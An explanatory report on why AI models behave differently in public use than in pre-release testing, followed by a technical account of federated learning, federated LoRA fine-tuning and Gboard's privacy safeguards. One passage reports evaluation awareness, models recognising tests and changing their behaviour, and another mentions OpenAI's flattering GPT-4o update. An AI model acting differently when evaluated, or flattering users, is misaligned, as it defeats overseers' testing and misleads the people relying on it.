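# How AI models change after release, and why they behave differently in public use than in testing

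## What is tested, what is released, and how the two can come apart

AI developers test a model before they release it, and they publish some of the results as evidence of how it will behave. The model can still behave differently in public use. In some cases, the developer has changed the model or the software around it since the tests. In others, the model is the same one that was tested, but its users, who far outnumber the testers, send it requests that the tests did not include. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions, because people use "the model" to mean several different things.

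### Models and products

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. The weights stay the same after training stops, even as the model answers questions, so a chatbot does not learn from a conversation simply by taking part in it.

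The public uses a product made up of the model's weights and everything the developer puts around them. This includes instructions placed before each user's message (the system prompt), stored notes from earlier conversations, tools such as web search, and the software that runs the model and may filter its inputs and outputs. Several products can use the same weights. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single language model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. The two could therefore respond differently to the same request for help with security research, despite having the same weights.

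Developers also move control of a behaviour between a model's instructions and its weights. OpenAI used to rely on extra cautionary instructions to stop its models from overwriting users' files. For GPT-5.6, it trained that caution into the weights, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes at release.) OpenAI also trained the model to follow rules on when it must ask a user to confirm a risky action, but kept the rules themselves in the system prompt, partly so that it could change the wording quickly if problems appeared.

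### From training to release

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then release it. Training a leading model can take several months, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies commonly save a copy of the weights partway through, called a checkpoint, to see how training is going. Freezing means choosing one checkpoint and leaving its weights unchanged, so that every test is run on the same version of the model. If the results are good enough, the developer puts that checkpoint into a product.

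*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out a fuller version for models that might be dangerous. The developer tests weaker precursors before a big training run, repeats the tests at intervals during the run, assesses the risk again before release, and then widens access as evidence of safety builds up. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 roughly followed this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before staff could use the model more widely. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of outside organisations then got access, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

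A developer may test more than one version of a model. For some of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined several checkpoints that had undergone broad safety training, several "helpful-only" ones from which it had removed safeguards and harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. The helpful-only versions help show what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but nobody outside Anthropic was going to use them.

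A product can keep its name while the checkpoint behind it changes. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.6 card that it is "continually iterating on our models", and that its scores for older models come from recent versions and may differ from those it published at launch. When Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed some of Astra's scores after posting them, a company spokesperson said that scores normally vary by a few percentage points, depending on the "exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". (A scaffold is the program that gives the model its task and carries out its actions.) A difference of that size hardly matters on a mathematics benchmark, but it would matter a great deal for a behaviour that is supposed to occur once in ten thousand responses.

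Many companies run an A/B test between testing and full release, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one. Because the split is random, the two groups send much the same mix of requests over the same days, and a difference in outcomes probably comes from the version. The comparison covers only the outcomes the company records. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, point out that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets its owner's goals. These figures don't measure whether a user could check the answer.

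### The rate of a behaviour

Take some behaviour that an observer can recognise in a single response. Its rate is the share of responses that show it, and that share depends on three things: the model M, meaning the weights; the inputs D, meaning the mix of queries and how common each one is; and the environment E, meaning the instructions, memory, tools, filters and serving software. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single query x has an elicitation probability, p(x; M, E), the chance that asking it once produces the behaviour. The rate is the average of these chances, with each query weighted by its share D(x) of the traffic:

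r(M, D, E) = Σ D(x) · p(x; M, E), summed over all queries x

A test estimates r(M, D, E). If M′, D′ and E′ stand for whatever holds after release, the gap between use and testing is

r(M′, D′, E′) − r(M, D, E).

Distribution shift is a difference between D and D′, or between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use.

An invented example illustrates all three. An airline runs a chatbot that should not promise refunds the airline's rules do not allow. In the tests, 80% of the queries are plain questions, and 0.5% of these lead to a wrongful promise. The other 20% come from upset customers, and 3% of these lead to one. Out of 1,000 queries, that makes 4 wrongful promises from plain questions and 6 from upset customers, for a total of 10, or 1%.

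| What differs from the test | Rate on plain questions | Rate with upset customers | Share of upset customers | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 3% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Inputs: a storm cancels flights | 0.5% | 3% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Model: a retrained version has a warmer tone | 0.5% | 6% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Environment: a filter stops half of all wrongful promises | 0.25% | 1.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
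| All three together | 0.25% | 3% | 60% | 1.9% |

Taken one at a time, the changes add 1.0 percentage point, add 0.6 and subtract 0.5, which would bring the rate to 2.1%, but the combined rate is 1.9% because the changes interact. The retrained model is worse only with upset customers, so its effect on the rate depends on how many customers are upset. With the storm and the new model but no filter, the rate would be 3.8%. An airline that saw only the rise from 1.0% to 1.9% could not tell what had caused it. To find out, it would need to hold two of the terms fixed and vary the third, for instance by running the old model on the storm's queries.

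The filter makes the gap negative, and published safety tests are often designed in ways that push it in the same direction. OpenAI ran its main safety tests of Astra without the product's system-level safeguards, on conversations built around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such scores are useful for comparing models, but they are poor forecasts of behavior in public use because the tests deliberately use a different D and E.

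### How large the effects can be

*DCAS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, shows the effect of the environment alone. It compares how often the same weights solve the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, when they run inside different agent programs. The model SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B solved 52.6% in OpenHands, 44.2% in Claude Code and 8.4% in OpenCode. Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, solved 29.0% in OpenHands and 18.4% in OpenCode. The extra training thus went with a gain of 23.6 points in OpenHands and a loss of 10 points in OpenCode. The 52.6% figure was reported elsewhere and the rest come from the paper's own runs, but a difference in procedure is unlikely to account for the 44-point gap between OpenHands and OpenCode.

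Vishwarupe and colleagues come closest to the formula above, writing deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the weights, S is the scaffolding, and C is the context, which covers the users, the type of task and the human oversight. They argue from the example of two imaginary medical services with identical weights, which no test of the weights alone can distinguish. One service passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

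They also ran an experiment on three models, with four sets of instructions and 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had been given scored how well each response helped a user check it, from 0 to 2. Instructions written to encourage such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. With about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, the experiment could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but the difference between the two models is clear. A developer therefore cannot assume that an instruction will affect a new model the way it affected the previous one.

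Changes in the inputs are harder to isolate. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divides WildChat, a public collection of a million queries to OpenAI models, by date, type of user and place. On MAUVE, a measure on which values near 0 mean little overlap between two bodies of text, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places 0.05. The study then compared small models trained on one slice with models trained on the slice that supplied the test prompts. The models trained on a different slice lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This figure is a share of head-to-head comparisons, not a 73% fall in accuracy. It indicates how much a small model gains from training on the same slice it is tested on, but it does not measure r(M, D′, E) − r(M, D, E), because both models in each comparison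 faced the same prompts.

The line between inputs and environment is partly a matter of convention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, counts new tools, laws and dialects as shifts that a language model may encounter. A web page that an agent opens is both an input and part of its environment, and an analyst can classify it as either if they do so consistently.

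E and E′ can differ in the test setting itself. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI cites it as one reason for caution about its alignment tests of Astra, and adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

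### Retraining, federated learning, online updates and memory

People say of many products that they "keep learning" after release. The phrase covers four different processes.

Periodic retraining repeats the whole sequence. The developer gathers new data, which may include users' conversations, trains a new checkpoint out of public view, freezes it and tests it. The new checkpoint, M′, then replaces M on a known date, and the developer can keep M in case M′ performs worse than expected.

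Federated learning trains one shared model on data from many devices or organisations, called clients, without giving the operator readable copies of that data. In each round, a group of clients compute contributions from their own data, and the operator combines these into a new shared model. The shared model doesn't have to be in use during training, and the operator can freeze and test the result like any other model.

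An online update changes a model's weights using data that arrives while the model is in use. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) distinguishes this from retraining. It groups systems that are retrained, however often, with those that learn from fixed datasets. This matters for testing because retraining leaves a natural pause before release, while online updating leaves none unless someone builds one in.

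Memory changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The product saves notes about a user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input the next time that user writes. Deleting the notes removes their effect, though the user may reasonably conclude from the changed behaviour that the model has learned something. In the formula, memory changes E, and does so differently for each user.

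People most often confuse federated learning with online updating. Federated learning concerns where the data come from, while online updating concerns when the learning happens, so either can occur without the other. Ten hospitals might train a federated model over one winter, then use it unchanged for years. A shop might update its recommendation model every few minutes from purchase records on its own central server, without any federation.

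### Early statements of the problem

Tan and colleagues use the name "emergent behavior risk" for the danger that a system will acquire new behaviour after deployment, either by continual learning or by interacting with other systems. Their example of continual learning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn from Twitter users, which picked up racist behaviour and conspiracy theories within twenty-four hours. They add that the danger depends on what the system can output, so a program that only labels names in a text can do less harm than a chatbot, even if both learn badly. They also point out that researchers ordinarily measure accuracy on examples held back from the training collection, which is a fair guide only if use resembles training. They give the example of a self-driving car trained on Swedish data, which would not include kangaroos.

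A year later, Shevlane and colleagues gave two reasons why testing must often continue after release. The first was "unanticipated behaviours": developers cannot foresee everything that will happen in a complex setting, where users invent new applications and new ways of prompting. The second was updates, such as further training on data from deployment or access to new tools. They proposed testing any update that could increase risk before launch, and repeating the whole process for large changes. They suggested judging a change's size by the amount of extra training or the improvement on standard benchmarks. But a modest round of training can change a model's manner while barely moving its benchmark scores, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed. These measures also work poorly for changes in a model's environment. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI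 added an appendix to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

Anderljung and colleagues emphasized the number of users, writing that broad release brings new information about a model because of the "creativity from a much larger number of users" and the wider range of tools and applications it meets. Some of what users find is useful, such as the discovery that asking a language model to reason step by step improves its answers considerably. Users also find faults. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, one user discovered that an odd string of letters made it malfunction. The string's elicitation probability had presumably been high from the start, but its share of the traffic was close to zero. With more users, someone is more likely to type such a string, even if the rate per query stays the same.

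## How federated learning builds one model from many devices

A keyboard app that suggests the next word needs examples of what people type on their phones, and those examples include passwords and private messages. Federated learning lets a developer train on such text without collecting it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and federated averaging, the algorithm on which most later work builds, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their second reason for training on phones was that people write messages quite differently from Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on easily available text would face a distribution shift in use.

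### Federated averaging

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right ones. In federated averaging, a central server and its clients do this one round at a time:

1. The server chooses a random group of the available clients.
2. The server sends each of them the current shared weights, w.
3. Each client trains its copy on its own data for several steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction.
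4. Each client sends back its new weights.
5. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples. The average is the shared model for the next round.

In symbols, a local step is w ← w − η∇Fₖ(w), where Fₖ is the loss on client k's data and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The server's update is

new w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ, summed over the clients in the round,

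where wₖ stands for the weights client k returns, nₖ for its number of examples and n for the group's total. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100. Adding the average change to the old weights gives the same result, so clients can send changes instead of whole models.

If every client takes part and makes a single step on all its data, the round has exactly the same effect as one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. Clients take extra local steps to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at one megabyte per second or less, to take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and to join only a few rounds a day. Computation on the phone is a negligible burden by comparison. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 10 takes 1,200 steps before it sends anything.

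Averaging the weights of separately trained networks often doesn't work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average was bad when the two models started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging relies on this second result, since all clients in a round start from the same weights.

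Taking more training steps on each client per round greatly reduced the number of rounds needed. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, among 100 clients. A small image network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each chosen client took one step per round, and 18 rounds when each took 1,200. When most clients instead had images of only two digits, the number fell from 483 to 173, but several intermediate settings were slower than taking one step. A next-word model trained on ten million social media posts, with each of more than 500,000 authors as a client, reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when clients took one step per round.

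Differences among clients did not always slow training. In one test, each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays was a separate client, and the model learned to predict the next character of text. More local training cut the number of rounds needed from 3,906 to 41, a larger reduction than when the same lines were shuffled evenly among clients. McMahan and colleagues suspected that longer local training helped so much because a few roles had many lines. But on the same task, very long local training could also make progress stall or reverse.

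The researchers simulated all these clients by splitting up existing datasets. They set aside several problems of real fleets, including data that change over time, clients that send corrupted updates, and rounds that can over-represent speakers of American or British English because the two groups plug in their phones at different hours.

### Why unlike data cause trouble

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show what goes wrong. Client A has the loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and client B has the loss 4.5(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The two clients count equally. Their gradients are w and 9(w − 1), which average to 5w − 4.5. That average is zero at w = 0.9, the best shared value, which is close to B's optimum because B's loss rises nine times as steeply as A's.

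If each client takes one small step per round, A returns w − ηw and B returns w − 9η(w − 1). Their average is w − η(5w − 4.5), the step that training on the pooled data would take, so repeated rounds lead to 0.9. If each client instead trains all the way to its own optimum, A returns 0, B returns 1 and the server computes 0.5. Further rounds don't help, because the clients return 0 and 1 whatever the server sends them. B would also return 1 if its loss were shallow, so the server gets no information about how steeply B's loss rises away from 1.

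Between these extremes, the number of local steps determines where the shared weight settles. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

| Local steps per round | Shared weight settles at | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.442 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.563 |
| Until each client reaches its own optimum | 0.50 | 0.625 |

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this client drift and proves that it can slow federated averaging even when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly, so adding clients or making gradients more accurate won't eliminate it. Smaller steps reduce the drift, but then training takes more rounds, which local training was supposed to avoid.

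Drift also changes which client has the higher loss. Moving the model from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers A's loss from 0.405 to 0.125 but raises B's from 0.045 to 1.125. Two operators with the same clients and data could therefore release models that perform quite differently for their users, just because one asked for more local training.

### Remedies for client drift

The simplest remedy is to keep clients from straying far. In FedProx, the method that Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) propose in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, each client lowers its own loss plus a penalty for distance from the weights it received:

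Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_received‖²

If A and B train fully under this penalty, the shared weight settles at 0.64 for μ = 1 and at 0.84 for μ = 10. It approaches 0.9 only as μ grows without limit. A larger μ also slows training. Each round closes 70% of the remaining distance to the final value when μ = 1, but only about 28% when μ = 10. FedProx also uses incomplete training from slow devices, which federated averaging commonly discards.

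Karimireddy and colleagues correct the direction of each step instead. Their method, SCAFFOLD, has every client store an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, while the server keeps the average of these estimates, c. A local step becomes

w ← w − η(gᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c),

where gᵢ is the gradient client i has just computed. At the best shared value of 0.9, A's gradient is 0.9 and B's is −0.9, so c is zero. Subtracting 0.9 from A's gradient leaves w − 0.9, and adding 0.9 to B's leaves 9w − 8.1. Both are zero at w = 0.9, so with these corrections each client's own training ends at the shared optimum. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes this as the ideal correction, which the algorithm has to learn over many rounds. Clients must keep their estimates between rounds and take part often enough for the estimates to stay current.

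A third approach changes only the server. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, treat the clients' average change, Δ, as if it were an ordinary training step and pass it to an adaptive optimiser, a routine that adjusts the step length for each weight separately. In their version of the popular optimiser Adam, the server keeps a running average m of Δ and another, v, of Δ², and then updates

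w ← w + ηm / (√v + τ),

where η is now the server's own learning rate and τ is a small constant that limits the adjustment. Weights tied to rare words seldom change, so their v stays small and they move further when a client does use the word. *FDA-Opt* (2025) gives the reason for running the optimiser on the server: a client usually has too little data for reliable running averages, and often stores nothing between rounds.

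An adaptive optimiser would not fix the problem in the two-client example. If A and B train to their own optima, their average change is zero at 0.5, and the server stops there whichever optimiser it uses. Reddi and colleagues similarly conclude from their analysis that carefully chosen learning rates reduce the effect of differences between clients but cannot remove it. In practice, a larger step on the server allows smaller steps on the clients, which limits the drift.

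Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, using 100 simulated clients, a fifth of which took part in each round. The table shows the number of rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. The one-step baseline makes one update per round, while the other methods make ten passes over each client's data.

| Method | Data sorted by character | 10% of data shuffled | All data shuffled |
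|---|---|---|---|
| One-step baseline | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| Federated averaging | 711 | 25 | 6 |
| FedProx | over 1,000 | 894 | 308 |
| SCAFFOLD | 286 | 16 | 7 |

With fully sorted data, long local training made federated averaging slower than the baseline. Shuffling a tenth of the data cut the number of rounds it needed from 711 to 25, so the worst results come from an extreme that few real groups of clients would match. FedProx did badly throughout, though Karimireddy and colleagues fixed μ at 1 and note that tuning might have helped. Li and colleagues had found that FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, but in highly uneven settings where 90% of the chosen devices could not finish their work in time. The two results are compatible if much of FedProx's advantage comes from using unfinished work that federated averaging discards.

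SCAFFOLD's lead disappeared in a larger simulation by Reddi and colleagues. They trained a next-word model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with 342,477 users as clients. Each of the 1,500 rounds used 50 clients, for a total of 75,000 selections, so most clients never took part and few did so twice. SCAFFOLD could rarely use its stored corrections, and its results were nearly identical to those of federated averaging. Federated averaging reached 19.5% accuracy, and the federated version of Adam reached 25.2%. On Shakespeare's plays, federated averaging and federated Adam finished within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

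SCAFFOLD is therefore better suited to a dozen hospitals that join every round than to millions of phones, for which an adaptive server is more practical. With either method, the operator has to pick the learning rates, and Reddi and colleagues point out that data for checking such choices are often inaccessible when they are stored on users' devices. The researchers picked the settings with the lowest training loss.

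### When every device has its own weights

Even without drift, the best shared model may suit some clients poorly, just as 0.9 is a poor fit for client A. Personalised federated learning gives each client its own final weights. In the simplest version, clients train a shared model together, and then each keeps training its own copy. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), each client first trains only the last layer of the shared model on local data, then the whole model.

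Other methods separate the weights from the start. In *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026), all clients share a body, which turns an input into general features, but each client keeps its own final layers. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes an intermediate design, IFCA, where the server keeps several models, each for a group of similar clients.

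For someone who wants to test the result before release, there is no longer a single M. If sₖ is client k's share of all queries, the overall rate of a behaviour becomes

r = Σ sₖ · r(Mₖ, Dₖ, Eₖ), summed over all clients k.

A service with a million phones may have a million different models Mₖ, one per phone, and the server may not have a copy of any of them. The operator can still test the shared model, but no user runs it in that form.

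Personal models also tend to fit a narrower range of data. If A keeps w = 0 and B keeps w = 1, both have zero loss on their own data, but A's model has a loss of 4.5 on B's. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of models that recognise physical activities, found that personalised models scored above 0.8 on their own client's data but between 0.55 and 0.7 on a test set drawn from all clients. A client whose data later change may therefore lose more performance with a personal model than with the shared one.

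Researchers evaluate these methods client by client because the average can be high even when some users get poor results. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning* records each client's accuracy on its own data and on other clients' data, the spread across clients, and the lowest score. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports that many clients gained less from taking part. It also shows that a ranking based on a few clients may not hold with more. APFL, a personalised method, led on almost all measures with 10 clients but did substantially worse with 100, particularly on a harder set of images.

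*FedAPM* (2025) finds that personalising part of a model can sometimes make clients' copies of the remaining, shared weights drift further apart.

An operator in this position can test the personalisation procedure instead of each user's model. It could personalise the model on data from volunteers, measure how each resulting copy behaves, and estimate how often the procedure produces a bad one. The estimate would hold only if the volunteers resembled the other users.

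### Fine-tuning language models with LoRA

Language models add a problem of size. In the original form of federated learning, phones compute the gradients, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, write that this limited how large a model could be. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the task smaller. It leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

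W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows (a "rank" of 8), together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W₀. Clients train and send only B and A, which together are called an adapter.

Averaging the adapters' Bs and As separately and then multiplying the results gives the wrong combined adjustment. Suppose two clients have matrices that are single numbers, with B = 1 and A = 1 for the first and B = 3 and A = 3 for the second. Their adjustments are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, which average to 5. The averaged factors are both 2, so their product is 4. Multiplying the averages brings in the cross-products 1 × 3 and 3 × 1, which pair one client's B with the other's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these "chimeric" because they correspond to nothing that any client learned.

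*CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of the error when all clients start a round from the same B and A. The error is the difference between the average of the products ΔBᵢΔAᵢ and the product of the average changes, where ΔBᵢ and ΔAᵢ are client i's changes to B and A. If both clients in the example started from B = 2 and A = 2, one changed both values by −1 and the other changed both by +1. The changes average to zero, but their products average to 1, which is the missing unit. The error grows as the clients' changes diverge, so long local training and differences between clients' data increase both the error and client drift.

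Researchers have found several ways round it, each with a cost:

- FFA-LoRA never trains A. With A the same everywhere, averaging the Bs is exact, but the model can learn only adjustments that fit the original A.
- RoLoRA trains B in one round and A in the next, so the two cannot adapt to each other within a round.
- FLoRA places the clients' Bs side by side and stacks their As. The product of the combined matrices is exactly the sum of the clients' products, and suitable scaling turns it into an average. The adapter grows with the number of clients, so ten adapters of rank 8 make one of rank 80.
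- FedEx-LoRA computes the error and adds the missing part to W₀, which means that the supposedly fixed weights change from round to round.

Ma and colleagues' own method, CFLoRA, uses the fact that BA is a sum of products, each a column of B times a row of A. In every round, the server randomly picks either the column or the row of each pair for all clients to train. Only one factor in each product changes during a round, so averaging is exact, and parts of both matrices are still trained. They tested CFLoRA on RoBERTa, an older language model, and on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and report better results than with earlier federated LoRA methods.

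FedSA-LoRA gives each client its own adapter by design. Clients share one of the adapter's two matrices and keep the other for themselves, which brings back the problem of testing a model that has as many versions as clients.

### Language-model results from 2025 and 2026

Most experiments with federated language models still use simulated clients. In *DP-FedLoRA*, Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on a single data-centre processor that simulated 20 clients, with two taking part in each round. Without privacy noise, seven federated algorithms scored between 42.1% and 45.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Federated averaging scored 44.6%, FedProx 44.7%, SCAFFOLD 43.7% and federated Adam 45.0%. The remedies for drift made little difference, perhaps because all the training examples came from one machine-generated collection and so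 varied little between clients. The gaps were wider on CRASS, a test of reasoning about hypothetical events, where SCAFFOLD scored 29.5% and FedProx 40.9%. However, most CRASS scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests that the test had 44 questions and that these two scores differed by five answers.

*EdgeFlowerTune* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran its tests on real hardware, using four types of Android phone and a small Nvidia computing board connected to a server over wi-fi. It left out iPhones because Apple's operating system tends to shut down background programs that use a lot of memory. The AI models had between 270 million and 1 billion weights. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 500 million weights on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

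| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.2% |
| Each device alone | 72.0% |
| Federated averaging with LoRA | 77.7% |
| FedProx with LoRA | 78.2% |
| All data in one place | 80.2% |

Federated averaging closed about 70% of the gap between training each device alone and pooling the data. Geng and colleagues used real devices but gave them shards of a public dataset, roughly equal in size, instead of their users' own data. This probably made the clients more alike than real phone owners would be, which would have limited both drift and the error from averaging factors.

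The devices seem to train correctly. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) describes the software that ran on Geng and colleagues' phones. It compares LoRA training on a phone with the same training on a server, across five models and six datasets, and finds similar results.

Phones are also becoming able to train larger models. In May 2026, Geng and colleagues called models with several billion weights infeasible for typical devices of this kind. By October, *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) had reported training personal adapters for three models of 2 to 4 billion weights on phones, using the phones' AI chips. On LaMP-2, a test of personalisation, the adapters raised accuracy by 21 to 29 percentage points and came within about one point of adapters trained on data-centre hardware. A nightly update took about eight hours. The training was not federated, as the phones sent no adapters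 to a server for averaging. A product that worked this way could give each user a slightly different model every morning, which its developer would not have tested.

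## Federated learning in public products: who contributes, what privacy costs, and how it can be attacked

Google uses federated learning to train models for Gboard, its keyboard app for Android phones, on what users type. These models suggest the next word, complete phrases and re-rank corrections. Google has published how it trains them, how many phones take part, and how one of the models performed in public use.

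### Gboard's original system

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google first ran federated averaging on the public's phones. A phone took part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a typical round, so the server selected about 130% of the number it needed and ignored the slowest.

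An early federated model for next-word prediction had 1.4 million weights and trained for 3,000 rounds over five days, on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its top suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older model built from counts of word sequences. That accuracy only matched that of a model Google had trained on its own servers with other text, but the federated model did better than both other models in A/B tests on live users.

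The phones did not use the new model for suggestions while it was training. Once training finished, Google ran the A/B tests and released the model if the results were good. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), this usually happens after several thousand rounds. Although the model is trained on Gboard users' own typing, they get it as a fixed checkpoint that replaces an earlier one.

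The phones sent Google changes to the model's weights, and such changes can reveal the data used to compute them. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), published by the British government body CDEI as part of a series with the US standards agency NIST, describes attacks that rebuilt nearly perfect copies of training images from weight changes.

Secure aggregation hides each phone's change but lets the server compute the total. In the usual design, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its change and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones have changes of 3, 5 and 1. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share −17, and the second and third share 8. The phones send 3 + 40 − 17 = 26, 5 − 40 + 8 = −27 and 1 + 17 − 8 = 10. None of these numbers reveals a phone's real change, but they add up to 9, the correct total.

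*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google used an efficient version of this method for Gboard, with thousands of phones per round. The method protects users from an operator that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A dishonest operator could insert its own messages into a round to expose one person's contribution, and no one has yet found a defence that works at this scale.

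### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

Secure aggregation does nothing about the finished model, which may have memorised parts of its training data. A keyboard that had learned someone's address could suggest it to a stranger. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the model. In each round, the system first clips every phone's change Δ to a maximum size C:

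clipped Δ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / C),

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the whole list of changes. A change shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C. The system then adds the clipped changes together and adds random noise to the total.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and four phones propose changes of 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 5 to a single weight. Without clipping, the changes add up to 5.8, most of it from the last phone. Clipping cuts the 5 to 1 and the total to 1.8. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 5, the result could easily be 6 or −4, which is too far from 1.8 to be useful. But Gboard's recent models combine changes from 6,500 phones in each round, and the same amount of noise matters much less when many phones agree.

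| Phones that push the weight up by 1 | Their combined push compared with the noise |
|---|---|
| 3,250 | 650 times as large |
| 65 | 13 times as large |
| 1 | One fifth as large |

The noise barely changes what the model learns about a habit that half the phones share, but it hides information unique to one person. If one phone repeats a small update over many rounds, the effect can still show in the model eventually, so the noise has to be strong enough to hide everything one phone contributes over the whole training run.

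The formal definition compares two collections of data, X and X′, that differ only in one person's data. Training has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every possible set S of finished models,

P[training on X gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · P[training on X′ gives a model in S] + δ.

When ε is small, an observer of the finished model can hardly tell whether a particular person took part. δ allows for a tiny chance that this limit fails. *Federated Learning in Practice* reports that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard models with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε between 0.994 and 13.69. One person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to about 2.7 at the lowest ε and about 880,000 at the highest. These are worst-case limits, and the real leakage may be far smaller, but a limit as high as 880,000 guarantees little privacy by itself.

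In local differential privacy, every client adds noise to its own change before sending it, so nobody has to trust the server, but the noise from all the clients accumulates. For these Gboard models, the server instead added the noise once, to the total. That gives a more accurate model for the same ε, but users had to trust Google to add the noise because they couldn't check what its servers were doing.

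### Moving the training to protected servers

The replacement that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 makes this step checkable. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's processor. The hardware keeps the data inside them hidden from the server's operator, and it can prove to an outsider exactly which program is running. The new system works as follows:

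1. A phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in protected hardware.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the programs that may process its data.
3. It encrypts its training examples, attaches the list of permitted programs and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to those programs, and only while they run in protected hardware.
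5. A permitted program trains the model, clips and adds noise, and releases only the resulting weights to Google's engineers.

The phone no longer computes gradients. It prepares one upload, and the servers do the remaining work. Google's experiments used as few as 14 server machines.

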